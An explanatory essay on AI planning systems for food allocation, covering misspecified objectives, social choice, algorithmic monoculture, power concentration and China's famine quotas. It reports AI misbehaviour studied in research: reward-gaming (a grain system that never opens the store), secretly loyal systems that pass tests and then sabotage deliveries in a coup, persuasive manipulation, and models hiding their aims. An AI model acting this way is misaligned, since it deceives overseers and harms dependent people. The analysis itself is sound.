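Mistakes are harder to spot when the omitted matter deteriorates slowly. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of farm effort between this year's calories, c, and soil upkeep, s, and suppose that welfare is

√c + √s, with c + s = 100.

Because of the square roots, the first units of either add more welfare than later ones. An even split gives the highest possible welfare, 14.1. A system whose objective includes only c ends at c = 100 and s = 0, where welfare is 10. If the planner requires at least 30 units of soil upkeep, the same system ends at c = 70 and s = 30, where welfare is 13.8. The floor recovers nearly all the lost welfare, even though nobody worked out exactly how much soil upkeep was worth.

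The faulty system could easily look like a success at first. If farmers had been spending 20 units on calories and 80 on soil, welfare would start at 13.4 and rise to 14.1 as effort moved towards calories. It would then fall, slowly until c reached about 80 and steeply near the end, while the harvest figures kept improving. Shadow prices would not reveal the problem either, because they measure everything in terms of the system's objective. By that measure, each unit of the soil floor takes away one unit of calorie effort and yields nothing. A minister who read the shadow prices every year would see only the calorie effort lost to the floor, and would always have a reason to lower it.

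*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better, but limited resources mean that the attributes eventually compete. A system receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and keeps improving its score as far as the limits allow. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. For example, if any soil upkeep were left, the system could still raise its score by shifting a little effort from soil to calories, so the process would not yet have settled.

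Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem relies on the condition that, for every level of welfare u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for optimisation to push welfare to u or below, however low u is and whichever attributes the objective covers, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

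The soil example does not meet that condition, because s cannot fall below zero and plentiful calories keep welfare at 10. If welfare were ln c + ln s, no harvest could make up for the complete loss of the soil. The even split would score 7.8, a plan with one unit of soil upkeep would score 4.6, and the score would fall without limit as s approached zero. The harm an omission does therefore depends on whether something else can replace what is lost, and judging that takes knowledge of soil science as much as of programming.

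### Keeping an incomplete objective safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the objective never changes and that the system pursues it to the end, and their remedies relax those assumptions. If a system holds constant every attribute omitted from its objective, any increase in its score also increases welfare. But the designers would need a complete list of those attributes, and with that list they could have included more of them in the objective.

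People could instead revise the objective as conditions change. In the soil example, they would tell the system to pursue calories while extra effort is worth more there, then stop it or change its aim as c approaches 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this produces steady gains if the system does not waste resources, if it does not change the world faster than people can respond, and if people can always change the objective or switch the system off. If the system might do great damage for a tiny gain in its score, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. In farming, the speed requirement is the hardest to meet, because a planner can move effort away from soil in one season but the damage may take years to show up in yields.

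Adding terms to the objective can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple model, that a small reward for a useful means can draw a system away from the end it was supposed to serve. Suppose a system managing a grain reserve scores 100 points for relieving a famine, then nothing during the fifty months the store takes to refill. That averages about 2 points a month. If the ministry also gives 5 points for every month the store is full, the system scores highest by never opening it.

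In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective would need. They model systems that know their environment and choose the plan that scores highest on a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, sufficiently capable systems produce results far worse than doing nothing useful, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the same model, random behaviour is safe because rearranging the world takes great competence, and limiting a system's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

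Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how likely such disasters are. The likelihood depends largely on whether real training produces systems that pursue one fixed objective as relentlessly as the proof assumes. Still, the remedy is easy to apply to a grain reserve. A ministry could let a system adjust monthly releases by a few per cent and refuse it any power over land, seed or the rules for its own revision. The ministry would lose some of the gains that a less restricted system might find.

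### Five objectives for one shortage

All these results depend on the assumption that a true measure of welfare exists and that the objective fails to capture it. But in a shortage, people disagree about what that measure should be. In an invented example, an aid agency has $150,000 and three districts with 1,000 families each.

| District | Food that families lack | Cost of a full ration per family | Deaths prevented by feeding the whole district |
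|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with good roads and most of the farmland | 40% | $100 | 3 |
| Refugee camp, where disease is common | 50% | $150 | 9 |
| Hills, where lorries cannot go | 70% | $350 | 14 |

Feeding everyone would cost $600,000. The same money, data and computer lead to five different plans.

| Objective | Plan | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | Full rations for the whole camp | 9 |
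| Worst-off first | Full rations for about 430 hill families | 6 |
| Equal shares | A quarter of a ration for all 3,000 families | 6 or 7, if a quarter ration does a quarter of the good |
| Need weighted by cost | Full rations for the whole plain and a third of the camp | 6 |
| National self-sufficiency | Full rations for the plain, and $50,000 of seed for its farmers | 3 |

A system that aims to save the most lives would spend $100,000 in the camp, where it prevents six deaths, rather than in the hills, where it prevents four. The hill families could object that they are the hungriest and get nothing because nobody built them a road, but helping them first would mean that more people die.

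The American philosopher John Rawls gave the worst-off priority in judging the basic institutions of a society. Under his maximin principle (making the worst position as good as possible), the hills would come first in a shortage. Schneider applies the same idea to a household. A Malawian family usually eats from one pot, so her calculation makes the meal rich enough in each nutrient for the member aged four or over who needs the most of it per calorie. This protects that person but makes meals more expensive for large households. Across a whole country, the expense has no obvious limit, because there will always be another family that is harder to reach. A common compromise gives extra weight to the worst-off without absolute priority. In this case, the plan would change only if a life saved in the hills counted more than one and a half times as much as a life saved in the camp.

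Equal shares are easy to check and hard for an official to manipulate, which matters a great deal where people distrust the agency. But a quarter ration may be too little to keep the weakest alive. "Equal" also has more than one meaning. If each district received $50,000, the money would feed 500 families on the plain but only 143 in the hills.

Weighting need by cost reduces hunger the most per dollar, but it doesn't necessarily save the most lives. Here it sends most of the money to the plain, where many families have a moderate shortage and few would die. National self-sufficiency also favours the plain, because its farmers can reduce the country's dependence on imports that a foreign export ban could cut off. However, measured self-sufficiency can rise while people have less to eat. A country that grows 80 units of food and imports 20 is 80% self-sufficient. If it stops importing, the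 figure rises to 100%, but its food supply falls by a fifth.

Better data could change some of these plans. If feeding the hills would prevent more than 21 deaths rather than 14, aiming to save the most lives would also mean feeding the hills. An advanced AI might well estimate this number better than the agency's staff, but it could not use that estimate to show how much more a hungrier family's life should count.

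### Food that people have a claim to

Tonnes and rations can also be the wrong things to count. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen explained many famines by the loss of entitlements. A person's entitlement is everything they can legally obtain by growing it, buying it with wages or savings, trading for it or claiming it as a benefit. A labourer who earns 40 a day can buy 4 kilograms of maize at 10 per kilogram. If a flood stops building work and his earnings fall to 20, while nervous buyers push the price up to 16, he can buy only 1.25 kilograms, even if the district's warehouses are as full as before.

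Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the five previous years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Rural labourers' wages had fallen far behind the price of rice. Critics such as the economist Peter Bowbrick dispute the harvest figures and think the shortage was much larger. Even if they are right, entitlements help explain why labourers starved while landowners did not.

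On this view, a planning system should count the households that can obtain an adequate diet, and treat total supply as one of several influences on that number. The World Food Programme's food-basket models can help estimate what such a diet costs, but whether a family can afford it depends on wages, rents and benefits. The system would therefore sometimes recommend cash or public employment where a supply-based system would send grain. It would need to check the local market first, because giving people cash in a town with no maize mainly raises the price of maize.

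Sen recognised that the approach covers only legal claims, so it is little help in analysing cases where soldiers seize a harvest. It does help identify a weakness in even a generous AI planner. Families who receive good rations at the operator's discretion have no entitlement to future rations unless a law gives them one.

### People not yet born, and animals

Future people have no wages or votes, and their interests are part of an objective only if someone includes them. In the soil example, they are the main reason for valuing s. Economists usually give later benefits less weight by applying a discount rate. At 3% a year, a meal fifty years from now counts for about 23% of a meal today, and at 1% it counts for about 61%. Changing the rate may therefore change the whole plan for the soil. The usual defence of discounting is that later generations will probably be richer, but this defence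 is weak if the plan would ruin their farmland.

If a planner doesn't discount future benefits at all, a slight permanent improvement to soil that could feed people for thousands of years might outweigh a famine now. Most people would reject that trade, and the planner could rule it out by requiring a minimum diet for everyone alive.

Farmed animals currently enter these calculations mostly as a cost or a product. The cheapest version of Stigler's diet included beef liver, but the problem had no term for the cow's welfare. A planner could give animal suffering a weight in the objective or forbid certain practices outright. Without either safeguard, a system told only to cut emissions might replace beef with chicken, which would greatly increase the number of animals on farms because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow.

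*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) discusses a planner who cares mainly about people's desire for meat and only slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the economy is rich enough, even this slight concern for animals leads the planner to discourage factory farming. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it, however rich the economy became.

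### A small share of an enormous harvest

That example is part of a broader argument about allocation after superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bostrom and colleagues look for policies that become more attractive under many theories of justice if AI brings vast wealth and risk, without choosing between the rival theories. They arrive at three desiderata for allocation.

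Universal benefit means that everyone put at risk by building such AI should share in the gains. Their example is a village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear the risk. Epsilon-magnanimity means that widely acceptable aims should be met when doing so would take only a tiny fraction of total resources. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its recent size, 5% of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. At that point, whether the rich give anything matters much more than whether they give 1% or 10%. Continuity means avoiding needless upheaval and concentration in who holds wealth and power. Most people, they argue, would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

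These are useful tests for a planner in a world of plenty, but they offer little guidance on the $150,000. In the shortage, a larger ration for one family means a smaller one for another, and no tiny fraction of the supply would satisfy everyone. Bostrom and colleagues restrict epsilon-magnanimity to cases where it requires giving up almost nothing, so it isn't a mistake that it doesn't resolve the shortage.

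Giving an aim a small weight in the objective does not guarantee it a small share of resources. Suppose the system gives c units to its main aim and s units to another. If it maximises c + 0.1s, it will put everything into c whether it has 100 units or 100 million, because a unit of c always scores more. If it maximises √c + 0.1√s, s receives about 1% of the total, which is 1 unit out of 100 and nearly a million out of 100 million. The generosity that Bostrom and colleagues hope for therefore depends on the main aim having diminishing returns, or on a guaranteed minimum for the other aims. Weighted sums are the standard form in linear programming, so designers would have to add that minimum.

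### Why counting preferences does not settle it

One way to choose an objective is to ask everyone affected and combine their answers. The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) why this is difficult. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank the objectives for the shortage.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
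| A | Most lives | Worst-off first | Equal shares |
| B | Worst-off first | Equal shares | Most lives |
| C | Equal shares | Most lives | Worst-off first |

Two of the three groups prefer saving the most lives to helping the worst-off first, two prefer helping the worst-off first to equal shares, and two prefer equal shares to saving the most lives. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by a majority. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first. An AI system that set the agenda would have real authority over the result even if every delegate voted freely.

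Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and he set three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may always get their way. With three or more options, no rule meets all three conditions. Knowing people's preferences better does not help, because the theorem already assumes that every ranking is known perfectly.

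Several replies weaken one of Arrow's conditions. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, had shown that majority voting works when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If three groups want a grain reserve of two, three and six months, three months beats any other proposal in a majority vote. This helps in choosing the size of a reserve but not in ranking the five objectives, which have no natural order.

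Other voting rules award points for each place in a person's ranking, which makes the result depend on what else is on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, Y wins by 7 points to 6. Without Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins by three votes to two. Whoever chooses the options could therefore change the outcome by adding or removing one that has no chance of winning.

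Sen and others reply that rankings leave out too much, such as whether someone faces mild inconvenience or starvation. If a planner can compare how badly off people are, or how much each would gain, then consistent rules become possible. Food is a promising case because health workers can measure missing calories and wasting in children. But one such rule adds up the gains and another puts the worst-off first, so the delegates must still choose between objectives.

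Sen also argued that a society can act on a partial ranking. In the shortage, a system could discard any plan that does worse than some alternative on all five counts, then let a vote or an elected body choose among the rest. People would still disagree about the result, but they could accept it because they accept the procedure. Studies that ask people to set the rule can help show how much they already agree.

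All of this takes people's rankings as given. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and conclude that consent would no longer be enough to make a bargain acceptable. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser. The delegates would need similar protection if the system that drew up their options also explained them, since its operator could influence the objective without casting a vote.

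## How control over allocation could become concentrated

An operator who can influence an allocation system's objective has some power over everyone who depends on the system. That power is greater when more people depend on the system and when they have no other way to get food. The extreme case is concentration of power, where a few people or organisations can decide for many others, who cannot refuse, leave or replace them. This could happen in a day through a coup, or over years through purchases that each looked sensible.

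### One system, one developer or one government

A country with ten farming regions might have a separate food office in each. All ten offices could download the same free AI model and run it on their own computers. A fault in the model would then affect every region at once, even though no company could cut off their access and no minister gave them orders.

If one developer built a different system for each of ten regional offices, a fault in one system might leave the other nine regions unharmed. But the developer could still raise its prices, retrain the systems to favour large farms, or withdraw service from a region that complained.

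A government could also take control of all ten offices even if they kept using different systems from competing developers. Using different systems would protect the offices fairly well from a shared fault or a commercial dispute, but it would not prevent a president from ordering them all to stop sending grain to a rebellious region.

These dangers need different remedies, since buying a second model could guard against faults in the first but would not restrain the president, which would take something like a court. They also increase the total risk. If the government made every office use one developer's model, any one of a software error, a contract dispute or an unlawful order could interrupt food supplies nationwide.

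### When all ten regions fail together

Suppose that each region's system has a 5% chance each year of failing badly enough to leave the region short of food, and that national reserves can cover two regions. If the systems fail independently, a national shortage requires at least three failures in the same year. The chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k regions out of ten. This gives 59.9% for no failures, 31.5% for one and 7.5% for two. The remaining 1.2% is the chance of a shortage, or about one year in 87. If all ten regions share one system with the same 5% chance of failing, a shortage comes in one year in 20. All ten regions then fail, and the reserves leave eight of them uncovered.

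| Separate systems | Regions on each | Years with a shortage | Regional failures that reserves cannot cover, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.8% | 31 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0% | 40 |

The average number of regional failures is 50 per century in every row, but regions that share a system fail at the same time, when the reserves are least able to cover them. Splitting the country between two systems makes shortages more frequent than with one, because the reserves can't cover the failure of either one, although most of these shortages are smaller. A rule that only required a second supplier would therefore achieve little here. If the reserves could cover five regions, the same rule would cut shortages from one year in 20 to one in 400.

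A shared system might also be more reliable than ten small ones, since one expert team can maintain it and correct a mistake everywhere at once. To cause shortages no more often than ten independent systems, it could fail in at most 1.2% of years. To leave no more regions uncovered in total over a century, it could fail in at most about 0.16% of years, so it would need to be about 30 times as reliable as each regional system. These figures overstate the advantage of separate systems, however, because a drought can hit neighbouring regions together whatever software they use.

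### Good advice that makes the joint result worse

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of identical crops that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can worsen decisions even without a rare shock like a crop disease.

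In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

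Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that makes each firm better off if it uses it, regardless of what the other firm does, even though both firms would do better if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that chooses second does better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

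The same thing can happen with relief convoys. Suppose two aid agencies have one convoy each, and there are three districts where a convoy would prevent 10, 5 or 0 deaths. The agencies choose their districts in random order, as the firms did. The staff put the neediest district first 57% of the time, and a shared program does so 59% of the time. (The calculation uses the Mallows model, one of the error patterns that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of districts in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for the staff and 0.465 times as likely for the program.)

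| Who uses the program | Deaths prevented by agency A, on average | Deaths prevented by agency B, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only agency A | 6.36 | 6.15 |
| Both | 6.17 | 6.17 |

Each agency prevents more deaths by switching to the program, whether or not the other has switched, but when both use it, they prevent fewer deaths in total than when neither did. If both use the program and it wrongly ranks the district with no need in the top two, a convoy always goes there, whereas a second independent ranking might correct the mistake.

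The loss in this case is under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on such losses in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Aid agencies could also remedy the problem by showing each other their assessments before sending the convoys, which rival employers would probably refuse to do.

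### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

Regions could buy models from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

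Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank real CVs, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. Still, if relief programmes ranked applicants this way, a hungry family turned down by one could find that applying to another added little to its chance of getting help.

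The same study found that uniformity also had advantages. When each firm could hire only one person and all used the same model, the people who received offers tended to receive several, so they got jobs they liked better. Applicants who sent 30 applications were then about twice as likely to find work as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. A shared system might similarly reduce the disadvantage for a mother who has time to queue at only one office. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024, so the exact figures are old, but the finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect better models to differ more in their decisions.

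*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) examines the simpler case of many copies of one model. Copies tended to be right or wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical records. A standard formula converts N forecasters with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

By this measure, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. If ten food offices ran the same model and all forecast a good harvest, their agreement would hardly be more reassuring than one forecast.

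These measurements depend on what counts as independent. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement between models rests on the choice of baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Most competent models may fail a very hard question even if they have nothing else in common. A ministry would therefore have to test candidate models on its own past droughts and floods, because their overlap on school-style questions may be a poor guide to their overlap in such crises.

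An office could also run two equally accurate models and send an officer to visit the families on whom they disagree. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have several such models, which disagree about individual people.

### A food distributor goes offline

Hackers broke into the systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American food wholesaler, on 5 June 2025. CyberScoop reported that the company shut down its whole network and paused deliveries to the supermarket chain Whole Foods. UNFI had to process orders by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

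UNFI supplies 30,000 grocery shops and works with 11,000 suppliers, so the effects of the June cyberattack spread widely. A food co-operative in Bellingham, Washington, warned customers that some shelves might look bare because UNFI was its main supplier (Security Affairs, *United Natural Foods Expects $400M revenue impact from June cyber attack*). On 16 July UNFI's chief executive told analysts that operations were back to normal (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025).

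In the UNFI case, many shops depended on one firm's computers. They ran short without any harvest failure, because UNFI could not match orders to deliveries. The reports do not attribute the shortages to AI, and nobody at UNFI was trying to control who got food. The harm was limited because shoppers, unlike families on rations, could buy food elsewhere. UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million and expected insurance to cover much of the damage.

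Separate firms can still fail at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that cyberattacks in the same period stopped online orders at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for more than six weeks and emptied some shelves at the Co-op grocery chain.

### How decisions move to the centre

The regions might hand over control willingly because coordination is valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of central ownership compares this value with that of local independence. They also calculate that 100 regions would need 9,900 one-way links to deal directly with one another, but only 100 if they dealt through a central headquarters.

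Headquarters also becomes better at enforcing agreements. A district that objects to its neighbour's behaviour can withhold only its own water or grain, while headquarters can shut the neighbour out of the whole network. This power could stop an upstream district from taking more than its share of a canal's water, but it could equally force a district to support the governor. American retail chains have moved decisions to headquarters, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that advanced AI would take this much further is theoretical.

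Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic centralisation could become political power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems search for and summarise news can influence what the public hears. People may also invest less in education, which supports civic participation, if AI reduces its rewards, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the effect of AI on education and democracy as an open question. They also cite evidence that American policy already follows the wishes of economic elites and organised groups more closely than those of average citizens.

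They also think that the political danger depends more on whether those in charge are accountable than on centralisation. A single food authority is easier to hold to account, because parliament can question one director and auditors can examine one set of records, whereas ten regional offices can each blame another for a missing shipment. It can also stop a region with a good harvest from closing its border to a hungry neighbour. But these advantages last only while parliament can dismiss the director.

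### Officials who can say no

A ruler who wants to starve a district currently needs clerks to change the lists, warehouse managers to hold back the grain and drivers to turn their lorries round. Some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through society, even under dictators. If AI systems and robots did all the work and obeyed only the ruler, this check on the ruler's power would disappear.

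The report, which is mainly about armies and governments, describes two kinds of loyalty in AI systems. A system might openly put a leader's orders first, or it might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. A food system with a secret loyalty could perform well in every test and then delay deliveries to the capital during a coup.

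The part of this argument about past coups is well documented. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. The claims about AI are forecasts. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this deception was still basic and easy to discover. Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems available then, and the loyalty scenarios also require governments or armies to rely on it.

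Human discretion can also do harm. A clerk who can refuse an unlawful order can also demand a bribe or put her cousin on the ration list, and an automated office might treat families more equally. Its designers could also make it refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law. This is difficult in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court both claim that the law is on their side. A food system would then need instructions about whose interpretation to follow, or a default such as continuing last month's deliveries.

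### Losing the means to leave

An office that still has experienced staff can switch off a bad system and return to the old method. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work, even before it can. For example, a ministry that plans to buy a system in three years might stop training harvest surveyors now. By the time it buys the system, it would have too few surveyors left to manage without it.

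A supplier gains bargaining power when it would be expensive for a government to take the work back, a problem known as lock-in. Suppose ration lists made by field staff cost $4 million a year and a company offers to produce them for $2 million. The ministry accepts and dismisses the staff. Rebuilding the team would cost $10 million, so with running costs, leaving the company would cost $30 million over the next five years. The company could therefore raise its price to almost $6 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. These figures understate the lock-in, because families would still need rations while the new staff learned the work.

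Kulveit and colleagues reason about incentives and do not measure lost skills. UNFI's experience shows why a manual method is worth keeping, but also that it may not keep the shelves full. AI might also reduce lock-in, because a rival's system could read the old records and take over much faster than new staff could. For that, the ministry would have to own the records and the right to copy them.

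### When people depend on the state for food

The loss of skills is one part of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need workers, taxpayers and officials, which gives people the bargaining power that Amodei fears they could lose. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

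In the milder version, people remain prosperous but decide less and less. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. For example, the owner of a valley might sell it to a data centre's power supplier because maize farmers could not match the price.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money to make up for lost wages, it would gain leverage over its citizens. Suppose a household earns 100 in wages and receives 20 in benefits. If AI reduces its wages to 10 and the state raises its benefits to 110, its income is unchanged. But a hostile official who stopped the benefits would now take away eleven-twelfths of that income, up from a sixth. Few people would join a protest if they could lose that much of their income for it.

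Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because oil states differ in wealth and politics for many other reasons. Many pensioners in democracies also live mainly on public money, yet politicians are often afraid to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers and taxpayers. In no country have most adults yet depended on benefits that AI companies fund, so the effects are untested.

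The scenario also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. If AI stopped improving while it still needed many human colleagues, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Unequal access to the strongest models

Someone with a much better model than anyone else's could gain power over food without owning a farm. A grain trader might foresee a poor harvest two weeks before the ministry does, buy up grain and sell it back at a higher price. The profit would pay for more computing power and a better forecast the following year. The ministry might also be unable to check the trader's claims if its own model was a year behind.

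Forethought expects access to the most advanced AI models to narrow. Fewer organisations may be able to afford them, and within those organisations a few executives or officials may reserve the strongest versions for themselves. Some of this had already happened by April 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test, and companies were using models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought's further prediction, that the leader's advantage could grow very quickly once AI can do AI research by itself, is much less certain.

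The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours accepts much of this argument but also sets out the case against it in *Extreme power concentration*. It points out that power is still fairly dispersed, since no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. AI research by AI may speed up progress only slightly, which would let competitors catch up. Voters, journalists and rival companies would also have strong reasons to resist a newcomer who threatened their influence. Competition could give grain buyers and small farmers better models too.

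Concentration might reduce some other dangers. A developer without rivals would be under less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would be able to misuse a dangerous system. But 80,000 Hours adds that the race to become that single developer might be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because losing would have such serious consequences. It considers the net effect unclear.

### Remedies that move power elsewhere

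Attempts to spread power can backfire. Detailed warnings about how power could be seized could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to act before a rival does. Closer government supervision of AI companies will make it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours notes that it may make it easier for officials. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in using the state to correct the economy, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

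Some remedies have fewer side effects. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials. Food offices could copy this rule, but delays in sending food can kill, so an office might require three signatures to stop deliveries to a district and only one to start them. A president would then need more accomplices to starve a region, while a local officer could still send food on the night of a flood. However, it would also take longer to shut down a fraudulent recipient list.

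## What central planning and markets have done with food

Several twentieth-century governments controlled their countries' food supplies, though no AI has yet done so. In the Soviet Union and China, officials decided how much grain each region had to hand over, and millions of people starved even though the harvest could have kept them alive. Economists have since reconstructed the harvest and death records well enough to explain much of what went wrong.

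### China: quotas from an old harvest

China's Great Famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. By then the state ran all farming. Peasants worked on collective farms, ate in communal kitchens, and could not store their own grain or move away. They lived on what remained after procurement, the state's compulsory collection of grain each autumn for the cities, for export and for its reserves.

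Most explanations of China's Great Famine combine a poor harvest in 1959 with excessive procurement. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that these two causes are not enough to explain it. In the 19 provinces studied, the 1959 harvest still left the countryside with about 2,330 kilocalories per person per day after procurement. The paper estimates that an average of 804 would have prevented deaths from hunger, and that 1,871 would have supported heavy labour and healthy children. Some rural areas must therefore have kept far less food per person than others.

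The areas that suffered most were often the ones with the best land. In ordinary years a province's grain output per head had no clear relation to its death rate, but during the famine a province with 10% more grain per head had about 1.4% more deaths. Officials had exaggerated the harvests of those years, so Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, soil, land area and population. They also found, using 1990 census data for 511 counties, that counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine.

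Meng and colleagues trace this pattern to how officials set quotas. The government fixed each region's quota before the harvest and aimed to take everything above what the region needed for food and seed. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they usually based the quota on output from at least two years earlier. The quota stayed the same if the crop failed.

Their example has two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food a year. In a good year region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five is bad, and both regions lose a fifth of their crop. The planners know these odds and want all three places to have the same amount on average, so they take 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year.

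| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Left in a good year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year if quotas followed the actual harvest | 112 | 112 | 112 |

In the bad year the more fertile region goes hungry and the poorer one doesn't, even though there is enough for everyone. The arithmetic is simple. The quota equals the expected harvest minus 134 tons, so

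food left = actual harvest − quota = 134 − (expected harvest − actual harvest).

A region's food supply therefore depends only on how far its harvest falls short of the forecast. If each region loses a fifth of its crop, A falls 40 tons below its forecast and B falls 27 tons below, because A's expected crop was larger.

Meng and colleagues estimated this shortfall for each province from 1954 to 1964 and found that deaths rose with it. They calculate that the inflexible quotas account for 32–43% of famine deaths, depending on what else they control for. This includes deaths caused by late relief, which they could not separate in the data from deaths that the quotas caused directly. On this estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes, such as the zeal with which local leaders carried out the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming.

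Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and over-reported them to impress their superiors. The government kept its quotas fixed regardless of that year's reports so that local leaders would gain less by lying. But this also meant that true reports of a crop failure did not lower the quotas. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders that famine was possible, but they collected the grain that autumn without adjusting for his warning. They began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, when much of the dying was over.

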